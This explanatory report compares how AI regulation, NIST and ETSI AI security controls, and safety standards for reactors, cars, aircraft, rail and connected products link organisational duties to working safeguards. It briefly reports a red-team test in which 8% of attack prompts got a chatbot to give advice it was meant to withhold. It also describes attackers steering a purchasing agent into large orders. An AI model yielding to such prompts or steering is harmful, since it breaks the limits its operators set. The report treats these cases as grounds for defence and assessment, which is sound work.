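If a provider's documentation claims that the system resists 95% of attacks, and the provider tolerates a drop of 3 percentage points, the system must resist at least 92%. If there is also a floor of 90%, a provider that claims only 85% must still reach 90%. The provider must record the claimed rate, the tolerated drop and the floor, along with their sources, so an assessor can dispute them.

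The floor matters most, because without it a provider could weaken the requirement by claiming less. Paul and Nandy would base it on a published benchmark, or on a harmonised standard once one exists. Until then, providers can look for a benchmark that suits them, but they must do so openly.

To test for "possible biases", the pipeline repeats a request while changing the user's apparent age, income, region or gender. It then compares eight features of the answers, including how cautious they are, how strongly they recommend something and how many figures they contain. The system passes if none of the features differs significantly between groups.

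This test can wrongly fail a chatbot or wrongly pass one. A chatbot that gave a 70-year-old more cautious investment advice than a 25-year-old could fail, even though the caution may be appropriate. A biased chatbot could pass if the provider ran only a few requests, because small samples rarely show statistically significant differences. Paul and Nandy accept that the eight features will miss some biases.

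The pipeline was tested on two company systems and compared with a manual audit by legal and engineering experts. One system was an advisory chatbot answering 12,000 questions a day, and the other wrote marketing copy. The pipeline found all eight problems that the auditors had confirmed in the chatbot and all four in the copywriting system. With the pipeline, the chatbot audit took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing what it had flagged.

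Some of the findings were serious. The company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing the risks. Over three rebuilds, the rate of made-up answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. Nobody had previously tested the chatbot against attacks, and in a test of 200 attack prompts, 8% got it to give advice it was supposed to withhold.

Another finding depends on what "detect" means. Staff reviewed 50 of each day's 12,000 answers, which the pipeline flagged as far too few to detect a 5% fall in quality with 95% confidence. If "detect" means seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of doing so (1 − 0.95^50), and 59 answers would be enough to reach 95%. Measuring the error rate precisely would take many more. Stating the percentages makes the check easier to dispute, but an assessor also needs the formula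 behind it.

The evaluation measured agreement with one kind of audit on two systems. It did not measure whether the companies fixed the problems or whether harm decreased, and the paper does not report the number of false alarms. The problems are breaches under Paul and Nandy's reading of the Act, which a court might not share. Paul and Nandy warn that passing the pipeline certifies a system only against the criteria someone has encoded.

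The pipeline leaves out organisational duties such as quality management, which Article 17 of the Act requires and EN 18286 covers. A company could use the standard and the pipeline together, with its quality management system specifying who may change a threshold and the pipeline applying that threshold. ETSI (2026) takes a similar approach in TS 104 008, which sets out a method for automated, continuing conformity assessment because one-off audits do not suit AI systems that change after release. Paul and Nandy note that TS 104 008 does not define which changes to a language model should trigger a new assessment.

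### NIST's control overlays

NIST, by contrast, is adapting controls that many organisations already use. Its publication SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for a particular kind of system. It can change a control's wording, fill in a value that the catalogue leaves blank, or add to the explanation.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a discussion draft from January, shows how this would work for predictive AI. One of its two example uses is a tool that scans CVs and screens job applicants. NIST first matches known attacks on AI to controls in the catalogue, then adapts those controls to the use. It assumes that the organisation already has the catalogue's baseline for moderate-impact systems in place.

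The draft adds that the least-privilege control, which limits everyone to the access they need, applies to AI agents and other software as well as people. It suggests giving each training process and monitoring program its own identity and limiting its account to specific data and models. An engineer could act on that advice directly. If a monitoring program has its own account, the company can block that account without stopping the screening tool.

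The draft gives eleven controls as worked examples. It adds explanation to each but does not change the wording of any requirement. It fills in a value only for vulnerability scanning, which should happen at deployment, after significant changes and at intervals the organisation chooses. Similarly, under the draft, organisations should not deploy models that miss their quality metrics, but each organisation defines its own metrics. Such an overlay helps an engineer see where a control applies to AI, but the organisation still decides how strict the control is.

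The overlays also focus on security. For the screening tool, they would help stop an attacker from tampering with the rankings. The draft mentions bias as a possible effect of configuration changes and asks organisations to analyse such changes, but it sets no limit on how differently the tool may rank two groups of applicants.

The project is behind schedule. NIST planned to publish the first drafts for public comment by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027, with AI agents last. When NIST updated the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026, the latest overlay text there was still the January outline. The update also renamed the project, because a September executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The page lists single agents and groups of agents among five proposed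 uses, but the company with the purchasing agent has no overlay text for agents to follow yet.

### ETSI EN 304 223

Europe already has a finished security standard for AI, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which ETSI adopted in December 2025. It is separate from prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces EN 304 223 to guidelines from the UK and US cybersecurity agencies and a UK government code of practice. Its 13 principles run from the design of a system to its disposal, and most of its provisions use "shall".

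The provisions differ in how precisely they specify a safeguard. Provision 5.2.4-1.2 specifies a mechanism. It requires developers who share parts of a model to publish cryptographic hashes, short codes that let a recipient check that nobody has altered the files. Provision 5.1.2-2 specifies a result, that AI systems withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, but gives no measure of success. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 specifies a process. The organisation running the system must choose controls for the risks it has found, and may consider the controls' cost and its own tolerance for risk.

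Provision 5.1.2-6 is particularly relevant to the purchasing agent. When an AI system interacts with other systems, its permissions on those systems must be "only provided as required for functionality", and someone must assess the risks of those permissions. The provision requires a result (limited permissions) and a process (risk assessment) but does not name a mechanism, so the company could use separate accounts, short-lived credentials or a proxy.

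An assessor could test the result by removing permissions one at a time and checking whether the agent can still do its job. If it can still submit orders without access to the saved company credit card, the company has to remove that access. But the test depends on how the company describes the job. A company that wrote "handle all purchasing by any means" could justify keeping access to the card.

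The provision does not require the 5,000-euro check, because the agent needs permission to submit orders, and that permission covers an order for 40,000 euros as well as one for 400. Provision 5.1.4-3 comes closer to requiring it. Where human oversight serves as a risk control, the provision requires developers or operators to design, verify and maintain technical measures for it. If the company relies on managers' approval to stop an attacker from steering the agent into large purchases, the payment check would meet this requirement, but a memo telling managers to be careful would not. A pop-up that anyone could click away might also meet it, because the provision requires the company to verify the measure but does not limit how often it may fail.

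## How functional safety standards derive a safeguard from a hazard

Before engineers design an emergency shutdown for a chemical plant, they have to decide how often it is allowed to fail. They follow IEC 61508, the general standard for **functional safety**, which is the part of safety that depends on a control system acting correctly. In an example from IEC (2004), a sensor that cuts the power to an overheating electric motor provides functional safety because it has to detect the heat and respond. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard without detecting anything, so it provides safety but not functional safety.

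IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998, after a long argument about whether computers should run safety systems. Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety* (2026) that until the 1980s these systems used relays, simple electrical switches that engineers found easy to understand. A software fault could go unnoticed for years until a rare condition triggered it, and software was easier to change than wiring. The current edition dates from 2010, and several industries, including railways, process plants and carmakers, have their own versions.

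### From a hazard to a number

A functional safety requirement states what the safeguard must do and how reliably it must do it. IEC's guide describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift to clean the blade. The hazard analysis shows that the blade must stop within one second once the cover has opened by 5 mm. The risk assessment determines how reliable the brake must be from how bad the injury could be and how often people lift the cover. An assessor can check the stopping requirement by lifting the cover and timing the blade.

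The second part needs a calculation. Suppose a chemical reactor loses its cooling about once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Without protection, rising pressure would burst the reactor and could kill a worker. The company plans an automatic shutdown, in which a controller closes a valve on the feed pipe when sensors show that the pressure is too high. Each loss of cooling is a "demand" on the shutdown. The company and its regulator agree to tolerate one such accident in 20,000 years, or 0.00005 a year.

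IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), the final draft of the first edition's guidance on choosing a level, gives the formula:

highest permitted probability of failure on demand = tolerable accident rate ÷ demand rate

0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005

The shutdown may therefore fail on at most one demand in 2,000. The company then looks up the **safety integrity level** (SIL), one of four grades of reliability:

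| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Accidents reduced by a factor of | Dangerous failures per hour, for safeguards in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

The reactor's shutdown falls in level 3. The last column is for safeguards that face a demand at least once a year, such as the brake on a blade that workers clean every day.

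The specification needs the number as well as the level, because the level alone is not precise enough. A shutdown that failed on 0.0009 of demands would still meet level 3, but the reactor would burst about once in 11,000 years. An example in IEC (2022) includes both level 2 and a risk reduction of 150.

IEC 61508 doesn't set the tolerable accident rate, which IEC's draft guidance leaves to discussion between regulators, those who create the risk and those exposed to it. If the company persuaded everyone to accept a rate ten times higher, the shutdown could fail on 0.5% of demands and level 2 would be enough. The draft European standard on AI risk management also leaves the acceptable risk open. Unlike that draft, IEC 61508 lets an assessor see exactly how much a more lenient choice weakens the safeguard, and requires the company to build to the resulting number.

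The company can also use several safeguards together. If a mechanical relief valve would prevent nine out of ten of these accidents, the shutdown could be allowed to fail ten times as often, which again lowers its required level to 2. But this calculation holds only if the two are independent. Under the final draft of the standard's general requirements (IEC, 1997), the safeguards must use different technologies, and they must not share a maintenance procedure, or a part or power supply whose failure could disable both. A company that cannot meet every condition must show by analysis that the safeguards are independent enough.

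### What level 3 requires of the designer

The designer first has to show that the whole shutdown, from sensor to valve, meets the limit of 0.0005. Hidden faults make this difficult, because a stuck valve may give no sign until somebody needs it. Suppose a valve sticks once in 100 years on average and technicians test it once a year. A stuck valve would go unnoticed for about six months, so it would be out of action 0.5% of the time, ten times the limit. Testing it every five weeks would reduce the figure to 0.05%, but that would leave no allowance for failures in the sensors and the controller, so the designer would probably add a second valve.

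The standard also sets a minimum number of devices, partly because the calculation depends on uncertain failure data. The minimum depends on how predictable the device is and on its safe failure fraction, the share of its failures that either leave the plant safe or come to light in time. Lundteigen works through an example for level 2, and the same tables give the numbers for level 3:

| Device | Safe failure fraction | Devices needed at level 2 | Devices needed at level 3 |
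|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor with complex electronics | 85% | 2 | 3 |
| Controller | 95% | 1 | 2 |
| Valve | 62% | 1 | 2 |

Despite its lower fraction, the valve needs no more devices than the controller because engineers understand simple mechanical parts better. A designer with good records from real plants can use a simpler rule that requires one spare of each device at level 3. Those records are hard to get. Lundteigen cites a suggestion from Exida, a certification company, that they cover 30 million operating hours in at least ten different applications.

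The standard then lists design techniques in tables and grades each one by level. For example, IEC makes no recommendation on a systematic check for error-prone programming features at levels 1 and 2, but "highly recommends" it at levels 3 and 4. A designer may skip a highly recommended technique but has to record the reason, according to Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended*, which reproduces IEC's answers to common questions.

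The designer also has to make the specification steadily more exact. Lundteigen starts from the sentence "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure". By the detailed design stage, the specification names the sensor, the card and channel that receive its signal, and the output that closes the valve. Koch's seven fields add similar detail for the purchasing agent, but the reactor's designer must also meet a reliability target.

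Manufacturers build some of the programming rules into their tools. The manual for a safety controller from the engineering company ABB allows one graphical programming language only up to level 2, and bans loops in safety programs written as text. If a program breaks certain rules, the engineering software will not load it onto the controller. This technical check enforces those rules even if the programmer has never read the manual.

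### Which links are governance

Most of the links between the hazard and the safeguard are governance:

| Link | Work on the reactor | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Engineers find that a loss of cooling could burst the reactor | Governance |
| Required risk reduction | The company compares the expected accident rate with the tolerable one | Governance |
| Integrity level and failure target | The company specifies a shutdown that fails on at most 0.0005 of demands | Governance sets a limit for the technical layer |
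| Design techniques | Engineers add spare devices and follow programming rules | Technical for the devices, mostly governance for the rules |
| Testing | Technicians trigger the shutdown and check that the valve closes | Governance, with evidence about the technical layer |
| Independent assessment | Outsiders to the project judge whether the shutdown is safe enough | Governance |
| Control of changes | Managers authorise changes after an analysis of their effects | Governance, sometimes backed by software locks |

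The finished shutdown system is the technical enforcement, since it closes the valve whatever the operators intend. Hazard analysis belongs to the governance layer because, although it is technical work, it can't itself stop a reactor from bursting. IEC's guide divides the standard differently, listing hazard analysis under "technical requirements" and management, documentation and assessment under "other requirements".

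The rules on who can assess the design become stricter at higher levels. At level 1, an independent person can do it. At level 3, IEC's 1997 draft recommends an independent department, or an independent organisation if the design is unusually new or complex, and it advises against relying on one independent person. Level 4 calls for an independent organisation. Assessors must have access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment, and they must make an assessment before the hazard is present, which for the reactor means before anyone starts it up.

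Changes go through a similar check. Suppose the operators want to raise the pressure that triggers the shutdown because the shutdown keeps stopping production unnecessarily. They have to submit a request that names the hazards the change might affect. Somebody then analyses the effect on safety, and managers decide whether to authorise the change. If the change affects safety, the company returns to the appropriate earlier stage, possibly the hazard analysis, and repeats every stage after it.

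The company also has to compare its original assumptions with experience. If the reactor lost its cooling three times in the first five years, the demand rate would look closer to 0.6 a year than the assumed 0.1. The permitted probability of failure would fall to about 0.00008, which is in level 4, so the shutdown would no longer be reliable enough even if it had worked each time.

Some evidence indicates that these steps address real causes of failure. IEC's 2022 overview cites a study by the UK's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The main cause was the specification in 44% of them, changes after the system entered service in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation in 6%. These figures suggest that a standard covering only design would miss most of the problems. However, the sample is small and contains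 only failures, so it cannot show how many accidents the standard prevents.

### ISO 26262 and hardware in cars

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. Carmakers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the driving situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid harm. Together, the ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, with D the strictest. A power steering fault that could turn the wheels at motorway speed would probably be level D, because the crash could be fatal, motorway driving is common and the driver would have little time to react.

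The standard then supplies targets for the hardware. Texas Instruments (2020), a chip maker, lists them for the top three levels:

| Measure | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single faults that are harmless or covered by a safeguard | At least 90% | At least 97% | At least 99% |
| Hidden faults that are harmless or come to light | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 90% |
| Dangerous random failures per billion hours | At most 100 | At most 100 | At most 10 |

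The percentages give more weight to more likely faults. A hidden fault might be a broken backup circuit, which does no harm until the main circuit fails too. Verification Academy's *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* states the same failure target for level D as less than one failure per 100 million hours.

If steering hardware only just met that target, about 80 in every million cars would have a dangerous failure within 8,000 hours of driving. According to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018), the newer edition of ISO 26262 expresses the rate as an average over the product's operational lifetime, a measure that reliability engineers had not commonly used. Under an average, a part could fail more often than the target as it wears out late in its life and still pass.

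To meet the targets, the carmaker could add a second processor that compares the steering motor's movement with the driver's input and cuts the motor's power if they disagree. The rating on paper leads directly to technical enforcement. The carmaker still does the rating, and a lenient rating would lead to weaker hardware, but the standard gives it less freedom to choose the final number than the reactor's owner has.

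These targets cover only random hardware faults. Design and software mistakes are systematic failures. According to In Compliance Magazine, ISO 26262 addresses these through safety measures in the verification and validation of the development process. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI components in cars.

### DO-178C and aircraft software

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets no failure rate for the software at all. Before the standard applies, engineers assess what a failure could do to the aircraft. The severity determines the software's level, which in turn determines how many objectives the developer must meet. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for this software, gives these totals:

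| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Another widely quoted count of the independent checks is 30, 18, 5 and 2 for levels A to D. It is three lower at every level, so the two counts probably treat the same three objectives differently. On either count, level A differs from level C mainly in who does the checking, since it has only nine more objectives but 25 more that need an independent check.

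Some objectives also specify how thoroughly the developer must test the code. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and its landing gear is up. At level C, the tests must run every statement, which a single test with the aircraft low and the gear up could do. Level B also requires a test in which the warning stays silent, such as one with the aircraft low and the gear down. Level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself, so the developer must add one at high altitude with the gear up. If a programmer had forgotten the altitude condition, only this last test would reveal it.

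Regulators then tie these objectives to approval. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, issued by the European aviation regulator EASA, accepts the standard as a way to satisfy the agency. A company that uses the standard should meet every objective for its level and produce records that show it has done so. The records are governance, but many describe tests of the code that will run on the aircraft.

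Rapita's table also lists failure rates, including one failure in a billion hours for level A. That limit applies to an aircraft system as a whole, and DO-178C does not require developers to show that their software meets it.

### Why software gets methods instead of a failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often hardware wears out by watching many copies of the same part. Software doesn't wear out, but if the shutdown program mishandles one combination of sensor readings, it will fail every time that combination occurs, and it may work perfectly otherwise. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, another extract from IEC's answers, explains that engineers do not widely accept ordinary reliability analysis for such failures. Random hardware faults are therefore generally the only faults for which a company can show with numbers that it has met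 a failure target. Adding spare controllers doesn't help, because identical controllers running the same program would all fail on the same readings.

Testing takes too long to demonstrate very low software failure rates. To be 95% confident that software fails less than once in a billion hours, a developer would need about three billion hours of realistic operation without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

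The reactor's shutdown is an easier case. About 6,000 realistic tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the software fails on no more than 0.0005 of demands, and a simulator could run that many. But it is hard to make the tests realistic. A reactor that loses its cooling once in ten years provides few real cases to copy, and the tests may leave out the unusual combination of readings that makes the software fail. Any later change to the program would also cast doubt on the result.

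The standards require methods that should prevent or find mistakes, such as restricted programming languages, reviews and tests, and they require more of these methods at higher safety integrity levels. But following a method does not prove a result. IEC 61508 defines level 3 by a probability of failure, but software qualifies for it based on how it was developed. The standard provides no measurement showing that software built with level 3 methods fails a tenth as often as software built with level 2 methods.

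The lists of methods also go out of date. *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024), a University of Edinburgh lecture, describes many of the listed techniques as outdated and most of the design techniques as dating from the twentieth century. The lecture incorrectly gives 2002 as the year of the last revision. The current edition is from 2010, but it is still 16 years old.

A careful method can also produce software that reliably does the wrong thing. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software worked as designed, but the design relied on a single sensor at a time and assumed pilots would react faster than they did. Checking the code against its specification could not have corrected either flaw.

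The best argument for required methods is that they address known causes of error and leave records an assessor can examine. They also depend on engineers being able to specify the software and read its code. Lundteigen gives this as one reason the 2010 edition does not permit AI in safety functions. For conventional software, use of the methods is good evidence that the developers took care, but much weaker evidence that the software achieves any particular failure rate.

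The reactor's figure of 0.0005 therefore combines a calculation about hardware with a judgement about software. The company can rely less on that judgement if it keeps the program simple and also fits the mechanical relief valve. The valve runs no software, so it could still open if the program contained an undetected fault.

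## How nuclear, rail, vehicle and product security rules join the two layers

A chemical company that follows IEC 61508 can raise the pressure at which its plant shuts down if its own managers approve. The operator of a US nuclear power plant also needs the government's permission for such a change, because its licence sets limits on shutdown settings. Laws on railways, cars and connected products use other methods to tie an organisation's duties to a working safeguard.

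### Limits in a reactor's licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors in the United States. Under the rule 10 CFR 50.36, *Technical specifications* in the Code of Federal Regulations, every reactor's operating licence must include technical specifications. These put limits on the machine and duties on the operator into one document. The pressure of the cooling water shows how the main parts fit together:

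| Part of the specifications | What it covers | Example for coolant pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | A value the reactor must not exceed | 2,735 psig |
| Limiting safety system setting | The point at which automatic protection must act | About 2,385 psig |
| Limiting condition for operation | The equipment that must work while the reactor runs | Enough working pressure sensors and shutdown circuits |
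| Surveillance requirement | Tests, calibration and inspection | Regular tests of those sensors and circuits |
| Administrative control | Organisation, procedures, records, audits and reports | Rules on who reviews an unexpected shutdown |

Salem Study System's *TS 2.0 — Safety Limits and LSSS*, an unofficial study guide, lists a pressure limit of 2,735 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), or about 189 bar, for the Salem plant in New Jersey. Above that limit, the pipes and vessel that hold the radioactive coolant might fail.

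The limit comes from the plant's safety analysis, in which engineers calculate how accidents would unfold. In an example from the NRC, the analysis uses a maximum of 1,325 psig, so the specifications set the limit at that pressure.

Reactors like Salem's normally run at about 2,235 psig. If the plant can no longer get rid of its steam, heat builds up and the pressure rises. Several sensors measure the pressure separately. Once at least two of them read more than about 2,385 psig, circuit breakers cut the power to the electromagnetic grips that hold the control rods. The rods fall into the core under their own weight and stop the chain reaction within seconds.

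The setting is 350 psi below the limit because the pressure can keep rising while the sensors respond and the rods fall. For reactors, the rule requires a setting at which automatic protection will correct the problem before the pressure reaches the limit. The same rule allows either automatic or manual action at plants that reprocess nuclear fuel.

The specifications also set out what the operator must do when a safeguard is out of order. If too few pressure sensors work, the operator must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy the specifications allow. If the pressure exceeds the safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, review the cause and wait for the NRC's permission to restart. A similar rule for the purchasing agent would stop all its purchases whenever the approval check failed a test.

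The specifications are attached to the licence, so the operator needs a licence amendment to change them. The operator proposes the initial numbers, much as a provider of high-risk AI proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the NRC has to accept them before the reactor can run. The NRC also publishes model specifications for common designs. The explanatory volume for one of them, *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005), has a separate section on the coolant pressure limit.

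A protection system can fail even when its settings are correct, as happened at Salem's first reactor on 25 February 1983. The system signalled a shutdown because a steam generator was low on water, but both circuit breakers stayed closed. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators found that the breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier, and that nobody had noticed because an operator had ordered a manual shutdown at almost the same moment. Poor maintenance had let a part in the breakers stick. Both the maintenance and the review of the earlier shutdown, which missed the fault, belong to the governance layer. The NRC afterwards required plants of this type to add a second automatic way of opening the breakers.

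A pressure limit makes sense only for a reactor with pressurised coolant. Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations that can also cover other designs, starts from general safety criteria. Operators must derive their operating limits from those criteria. Where a release of radioactive material could exceed the criteria, they must also derive limits on how much of it the plant holds. The specifications must still contain limiting conditions for the equipment that safety depends on.

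### Automatic brakes on US railways

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, passed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the driver had missed the signal because he was texting. The signal was correctly showing red, but the train had no equipment to stop it automatically when he did not respond. The NTSB named this as a contributing factor.

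Congress reacted within weeks. The Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008 required **positive train control** (PTC) on main lines with regular passenger services and on busy freight lines that carry certain toxic chemicals. METRO Magazine's *FRA Announces Full Implementation of PTC on U.S. Railroads* (2020) lists four events that such a system must be designed to prevent:

- collisions between trains
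- derailments caused by excessive speed
- trains entering an established work zone
- trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

The law prescribed these results and the means, automatic control of the train, but railways could choose between different technical designs. In the most common design, a computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position by satellite and receives signals, speed limits and switch positions by radio. It keeps calculating how far the train needs to stop:

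stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

A passenger train travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and braking at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 900 metres to stop. If the driver approaches a red signal without slowing down, the computer warns the driver and, if the driver still does nothing, applies the brakes while the train has 900 metres plus a safety margin left. A heavy freight train that brakes at only 0.15 metres per second squared needs more than 1,300 metres even at 20 metres per second, so the computer also needs correct data on the train's weight and length.

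Congress set a deadline of 31 December 2015 for railways to install positive train control (PTC). They had to equip thousands of locomotives, build radio networks and make one company's locomotives work with another's tracks. In 2015, with most of the work unfinished, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, Amtrak and the largest freight railways, for example, had to be running PTC or testing it in service on most of the territories or route miles that required it.

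| Date | PTC coverage of required route miles |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2019 | Almost 48,050 of nearly 58,000 miles, about 83% |
| 30 September 2020 | 99.6%, with about 223 miles left |
| 29 December 2020 | All 57,536 miles |

The first row comes from METRO Magazine and the second from the Federal Railroad Administration (2020), the US rail safety regulator. On the last date, the agency also announced that it had certified the PTC system of every railway that owned or controlled the tracks. AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines* reports that the mandate covered 41 railways, including 28 commuter lines.

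The NTSB concluded that a working PTC system would have prevented two fatal crashes that happened during the delay. In May 2015, an Amtrak train entered a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph, and eight people died. In December 2017, another Amtrak train entered a 30 mph curve in Washington State at 78 mph, and three people died. The railway there had installed PTC equipment but had not yet switched it on. Insurance Journal's *Administration Says Railroads Have Met Safety Technology Deadline* (2020) reports that the board has reached the same conclusion about many other fatal accidents.

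PTC was also expensive. When the Federal Railroad Administration wrote the detailed rules in 2010, it estimated costs of $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years, depending on the discount rate. It estimated the safety benefits at $440 million to $674 million. Because the costs were about 20 times the benefits, the agency probably would not have ordered PTC on this scale if Congress had not required it.

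Even full coverage of the required miles leaves gaps, because those miles make up only roughly 40% of the US rail network. Positive train control also does not prevent a collision with a lorry stuck on a level crossing. It protects a work zone only if somebody has entered it into the system, so a dispatcher who forgets can leave workers exposed even when every computer works correctly. The Amtrak Office of Inspector General's *Amtrak Expects Positive Train Control will be Interoperable with Other Railroads* (2020) found that Amtrak could not fully measure its system's reliability. Certification showed that the system met the technical requirements, but Amtrak would need better data to know how often it failed in daily use.

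### Approving the carmaker and the car

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep through its internet-connected entertainment system. They could cut the engine's power to the wheels on a motorway and disable the brakes at low speed. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. No single reading, like the pressure in a reactor, would have shown the danger beforehand. An automatic brake like a train's would not have helped either, because the attackers were sending commands to the brakes.

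UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, deals with such attacks by requiring governments to assess both the carmaker and the car. It applies in countries with **type approval**, where an authority must approve a model before the maker can sell it. In the EU, it has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024.

The carmaker first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system. The authority, or a test organisation working for it, checks that the company has processes for finding risks, testing its vehicles, monitoring attacks and responding to them. The processes must cover development, production and the years after sale. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the company must report on its monitoring at least once a year.

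Each vehicle type needs its own approval in addition to the carmaker's certificate. For each type, the carmaker must identify the critical parts, assess the risks exhaustively, protect the vehicle against them and test whether the protection works. The regulation lists threats and matching mitigations. For example, the vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives, to protect against false messages sent by an impostor. If a listed mitigation is unsuitable or insufficient, the carmaker must use another appropriate one. The authority or test organisation then tests a vehicle to verify that the carmaker has installed the measures it documented.

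A carmaker that has good procedures but leaves the entertainment system connected to the brakes without protection should therefore fail the vehicle assessment. The regulation requires the authority to refuse approval if, among other things, the carmaker has not protected the vehicle against the risks it identified or has not tested the vehicle sufficiently. The carmaker also needs a valid certificate, however well protected the vehicle is. If the authority later withdraws the certificate, the vehicle-type approvals that depended on it come under review and may also end.

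This arrangement is stronger than a certificate for a management system alone, but it doesn't set a precise security target. The regulation repeatedly uses words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate", and it doesn't state how long a car must withstand a skilled attacker, so two authorities could reach different decisions about the same car. The rules also need regular updates. In September 2026, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, GRVA, adopted amendments on how carmakers identify the software in a vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

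### Security rules for connected products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, makes a similar pairing for most products with software or a network connection, from password managers to industrial controllers. Its first annex has one part on the properties of the product and another on how the maker handles vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A smart door lock shows the difference:

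| Requirement | What it could mean for the lock | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from unauthorised access | A phone must prove its identity before the lock opens | Product |
| Secure default settings | The lock has no factory password shared with every other lock | Product |
| Limited attack surface | The maker removes network services that the lock doesn't need | Product |
| Record of components | The maker lists the software inside the lock | Maker |
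| Prompt repair of vulnerabilities | The maker fixes a flaw and sends a free security update | Maker, with an effect on the product |
| Disclosure policy | Researchers know where to report a flaw and what happens next | Maker |

The maker must support the product for at least five years unless people will normally use it for less time. Without that duty, a lock that was secure when sold could become easy to open a year later, when somebody found a flaw in its software. Prompt updates are still a poor substitute for secure design, because burglars can use a flaw before the update arrives.

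Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

The Act's product requirements are broad, so the European Commission asked for 41 supporting standards. General standards on secure development and handling vulnerabilities are due by 30 August 2026, and standards for particular types of product by 30 October 2026. The general technical standards are due by 30 October 2027. ETSI's drafts for particular products start from how people use the product and the attacks it is likely to face, then set security requirements and describe how an assessor can check them.

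A maker needs this kind of detail to turn "protection from unauthorised access" into a control. Suppose the door lock accepts a four-digit code and allows one guess a second. A device could try all 10,000 codes in less than three hours. If the lock paused for a minute after every five wrong guesses, trying them all would take about a day and a half. With both the pause and a six-digit code, it would take more than four months. Under the Act alone, the maker and the assessor would have to argue over whether four digits were enough. A product standard can set the code length and the pause, and an assessor can test both in minutes.

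Product standards can also have gaps. In January 2025 the Commission cited EN 18031, a series of security standards for internet-connected radio equipment under an older EU directive, but with restrictions. Parts of the standards allowed products that let users choose not to set a password. The Commission withheld the presumption of conformity from such products, so their makers had to go to an outside assessor.

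The Cyber Resilience Act gives authorities less control before sale than Regulation 155 does. Makers assess the conformity of most products themselves. A smart lock is on the Act's list of "important" products, so its maker can do this only if it fully applies harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable European certification scheme. Otherwise, the maker needs an independent assessor. Firewalls are in a higher class and generally need outside assessment or certification even if the maker follows a standard. Authorities usually act on self-assessed products after they go on sale, when they can order the maker to correct, withdraw or recall them.

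The Act exempts cars covered by the EU's vehicle safety rules, but it can still apply to a home charger. An attacker might use a flaw in the charger to reach the car, so the car and charger manufacturers have to exchange information even though they work under different rules. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026), a paper on software-defined vehicles, proposes a way to trace vulnerabilities across this boundary.

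### The UN rules on automated driving

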